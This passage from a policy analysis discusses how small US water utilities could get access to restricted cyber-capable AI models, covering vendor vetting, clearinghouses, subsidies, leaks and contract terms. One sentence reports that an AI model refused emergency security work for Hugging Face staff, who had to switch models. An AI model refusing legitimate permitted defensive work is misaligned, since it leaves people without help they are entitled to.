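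Glasswing's launch partners were mostly keystone defenders. Joshua Corman, who leads a project on protecting water utilities at the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, told a House subcommittee in May that the early members included no makers of industrial control systems, the equipment that runs pumps and valves (*Testimony of Joshua Corman*, 2026). Nextgov reported that some of these suppliers were still in the process of getting access (*Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout*, 2026). Anthropic's expansion in June did reach the water and power sectors.

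### A water utility with one operator

More than 81% of American community water systems serve fewer than 3,300 people, according to *Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale* (Tisdale, 2026). Tisdale, a former White House and congressional adviser, describes plants where a single operator also drives, reads meters and handles phone calls, perhaps with a part-time helper. Hackers do attack small systems. In January 2024, hackers linked to Russia made water tanks overflow in Muleshoe, Texas, a town of fewer than 5,500 people.

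Suppose a utility's operator wants to use a restricted model to check the system that controls the pumps. Under differential access, the developer or an outside body would first examine the utility's legal status, its security and the people who would use the account. The utility would probably fail this check. The paper strongly recommends giving advanced access only to organisations with at least moderate security and a record of handling incidents, but many of the critical actors it proposes to prioritise have neither.

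One proposal is to give the model to companies that serve utilities. The developer would vet the manufacturer of a utility's pump controllers, or a security firm with hundreds of utilities as customers. That company would then only have to confirm that the utility is genuine and controls the equipment it wants checked.

The utility would therefore get a tool built on the model. The manufacturer would run the model on the controller's software, the security firm would use it to check the utility's settings, and the utility would receive a short list of things to change. Finding many of these may not require a restricted model. The paper reviews five well-known attacks on infrastructure and concludes that bad configuration was the main problem in every one. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, the remote login did not ask for a second proof of identity, which a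 cheap model or a checklist could catch.

Only the manufacturer can fix a flaw in the controller's own software, and somebody then has to install the patch. Corman warns that such devices are often hard to patch. They may also contain open-source components that nobody has listed, so a flaw that volunteers have fixed elsewhere can remain in the device. Tisdale recommends paying for "circuit riders", specialists who would travel between small utilities to install patches. Where no patch exists, the safest fix may be to disconnect the controller from the internet, though this makes it less convenient to operate.

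OpenAI has since set up something close to this. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (3 September 2026) commits $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help, with water utilities among the priorities. It includes a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among state and local authorities. Participants get hands-on help checking findings and coordinating repairs. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the pilot will last six months. OpenAI has not disclosed how many organisations will be in the first group, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*.

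Membership bodies may also miss the utilities that most need help. Corman says only about 420 of the country's 53,000 community water systems belong to the water sector's information-sharing centre.

### What the think tanks propose

CSIS wants the government to be a clearinghouse for flaws and patches, a role that the June executive order had already assigned to the Treasury. It also wants Congress to fund repairs at local utilities, small firms and open-source projects, and the government to lend experts who can write patches for unusual industrial systems. Six months after officials set a new security baseline, federal agencies would buy only software that met it. Google's charitable arm paid for the CSIS work, and Google sells AI and security products.

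Kertai and Castro (2026) propose joint environments in which agencies and developers would test models against realistic attacks. Their paper, *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, was written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. It also proposes a one-time $500 million matching credit to share the cost of using frontier models to find and fix flaws in critical or widely used systems.

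In a proposal for RUSI, Hurel suggests that companies and governments agree on published standards for who gets which kind of access, with some recourse for those refused. The standards would borrow from ordinary computer security, where users get only the access a task requires and only for as long as the task takes. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) gives a related reason for such rules: when a model is fully closed, its value for defence depends on a vendor's private decisions about who may use it.

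### Vetting at scale

OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September. If each application took two hours to review, vetting every community water system in the United States would occupy about 53 people for a year. Hospitals, schools and councils would add to that work.

Vetting vendors instead makes the task manageable, but a vendor then decides which utilities to serve and what to charge them. RUSI's published standards would help both vendors and utilities, particularly if one developer accepted another's checks. Somebody would still have to do the checking. Hurel concedes that standards bodies are slow, and proposes agreeing a minimum set of rules now and formal standards later.

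A clearinghouse would avoid some of the vetting, because a utility that receives a confirmed finding and a patch doesn't need access to the model. The joint testing that ITIF proposes would avoid most of the vetting because it involves few organisations, but that also means it would reach few utilities directly.

Tisdale helped design an existing federal grant programme for local cybersecurity and now says it fails rural water systems. Applicants must spend their own money first and wait for reimbursement, and those with professional grant writers do best. ITIF's matching credit could easily have the same problem unless Congress waived the match for small utilities.

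### Leaks and misuse

In the best-known leak of a restricted model, a small group reached Mythos Preview in April, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2026). The group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess where the model was hosted, and reportedly did not use the model for attacks. Because the access did not come through a defender, stricter vetting of water utilities would not have prevented it. Tighter limits on what a contractor could reach might have, which is a point in favour of RUSI's approach.

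Giving utilities a tool also limits the damage from a stolen password, since the thief would see only one utility's results and could not direct the model at anyone else. But the vendor would hold the results for all its customers, and would need much better security than any of them. A clearinghouse has the same weakness on a larger scale. Joint testing environments can keep the model in one controlled place, but a realistic copy of a power company's network would be worth stealing. The funding that CSIS and ITIF propose would not prevent leaks unless it came with security conditions, and it would add users.

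A developer's usage records could expose a defender's unrepaired flaws. The 2025 paper suggests technical remedies, such as analysing encrypted records without decrypting them, but mostly presents them as possibilities that need more research.

Governments can misuse access too. An intelligence agency that finds an unknown flaw may prefer to keep it secret and use it for spying. CSIS recommends that officials not withhold any flaws they discover while reviewing new models, because a rival such as China could find the same ones within months. Outsiders would find it hard to verify compliance, but this is a sensible condition for early access.

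### Too few people to act on the findings

Better access rules do little for a utility that has no staff to fix flaws. RUSI's standards would not supply those staff, and joint testing might give them more flaws to fix. The clearinghouse can at least put the most urgent flaws first. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that frontier AI tools remain unreliable and hard to build safely into working systems, so an agency needs skilled people to manage the tools as well as to fix flaws.

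ITIF's $500 million credit could pay for travelling specialists, if Congress allowed it. Divided equally among 53,000 water systems, the money would come to about $9,400 each, too little to hire anyone for long. If a specialist cost $150,000 a year, it would instead fund about 3,300 of them for a year, or one for every 16 systems, which seems a much better use of it. But Kertai and Castro want the credit to cover critical systems of every kind, not just water, and a one-time payment would leave the specialists without funding in the second year.

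CSIS's combination of funds and technical help therefore comes closest to meeting the utility's needs. CSIS's purchasing rule could also help, because a manufacturer that fixed its software to keep federal customers would probably sell the same version to everyone else.

### Contract terms against sudden withdrawal

An organisation that gets access can still lose it. A public body can protect itself partly through its contract, though the right terms depend on who withdraws the model and why.

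A notice period protects an agency when the developer withdraws access for commercial reasons. It should be at least as long as the agency needs to move its work to another model, perhaps 90 days. This is not an unusual demand, because developers commonly announce in advance when they will retire older commercial models. Notice is harder to get for restricted models, because a developer must be able to suspend a stolen account immediately. Anthropic's clause leaves withdrawal to its sole discretion. A fairer clause would allow immediate suspension of the affected account, followed by written reasons and a review within days.

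In June, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the export order, so no notice period would have helped. A contract could still require the company to tell the agency about such an order the same day, apply for a licence on its behalf and challenge the order in court. According to RUSI, Microsoft has already publicly promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe. That promise concerns cloud services in general, and European agencies that use AI models would want similar wording in their contracts with developers. Litigation may also be too slow. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court 17 days after the company sued, which is quick for a court but almost as long as the whole June interruption.

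Continued access to older versions would have been more useful. The June order did not cover Mythos Preview, so organisations that had kept it could continue their work. A contract could require the developer to keep the previous version available for a year after each launch. The Pentagon already has the strongest form of this arrangement, since Anthropic cannot alter or switch off the copies of Claude on military systems. Most public bodies could not run their own copy, and developers are unlikely to give their most dangerous models to many customers.

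The agency also needs a substitute that it has tested. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) recounts how Hugging Face's staff had to switch models during an emergency after their first choice, Anthropic's Opus, refused the work. A contract can make switching easier by letting the agency export its instructions, logs and past findings in a form that other models can use. The agency could then rerun the previous month's scans on the substitute every quarter and count the confirmed flaws it misses. US Cyber Command's systems for switching between models are an example of such preparation, though they are a technical measure rather than a contract term.

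Britain's memoranda with the developers don't entitle it to notice of new models. Many government contracts are not public, so some agencies may have better terms than outsiders can see.

The water utility's position is weaker, because its contract is with a vendor. If the developer stops approving the vendor's product, the utility loses its tool even if it has broken no rules. Its contract should therefore oblige the vendor to continue the service with another model, and should fix the price after any subsidy ends. OpenAI intended its $1 billion to be used within six months of September, so a utility that joined in the autumn could face a bill by March 2027.
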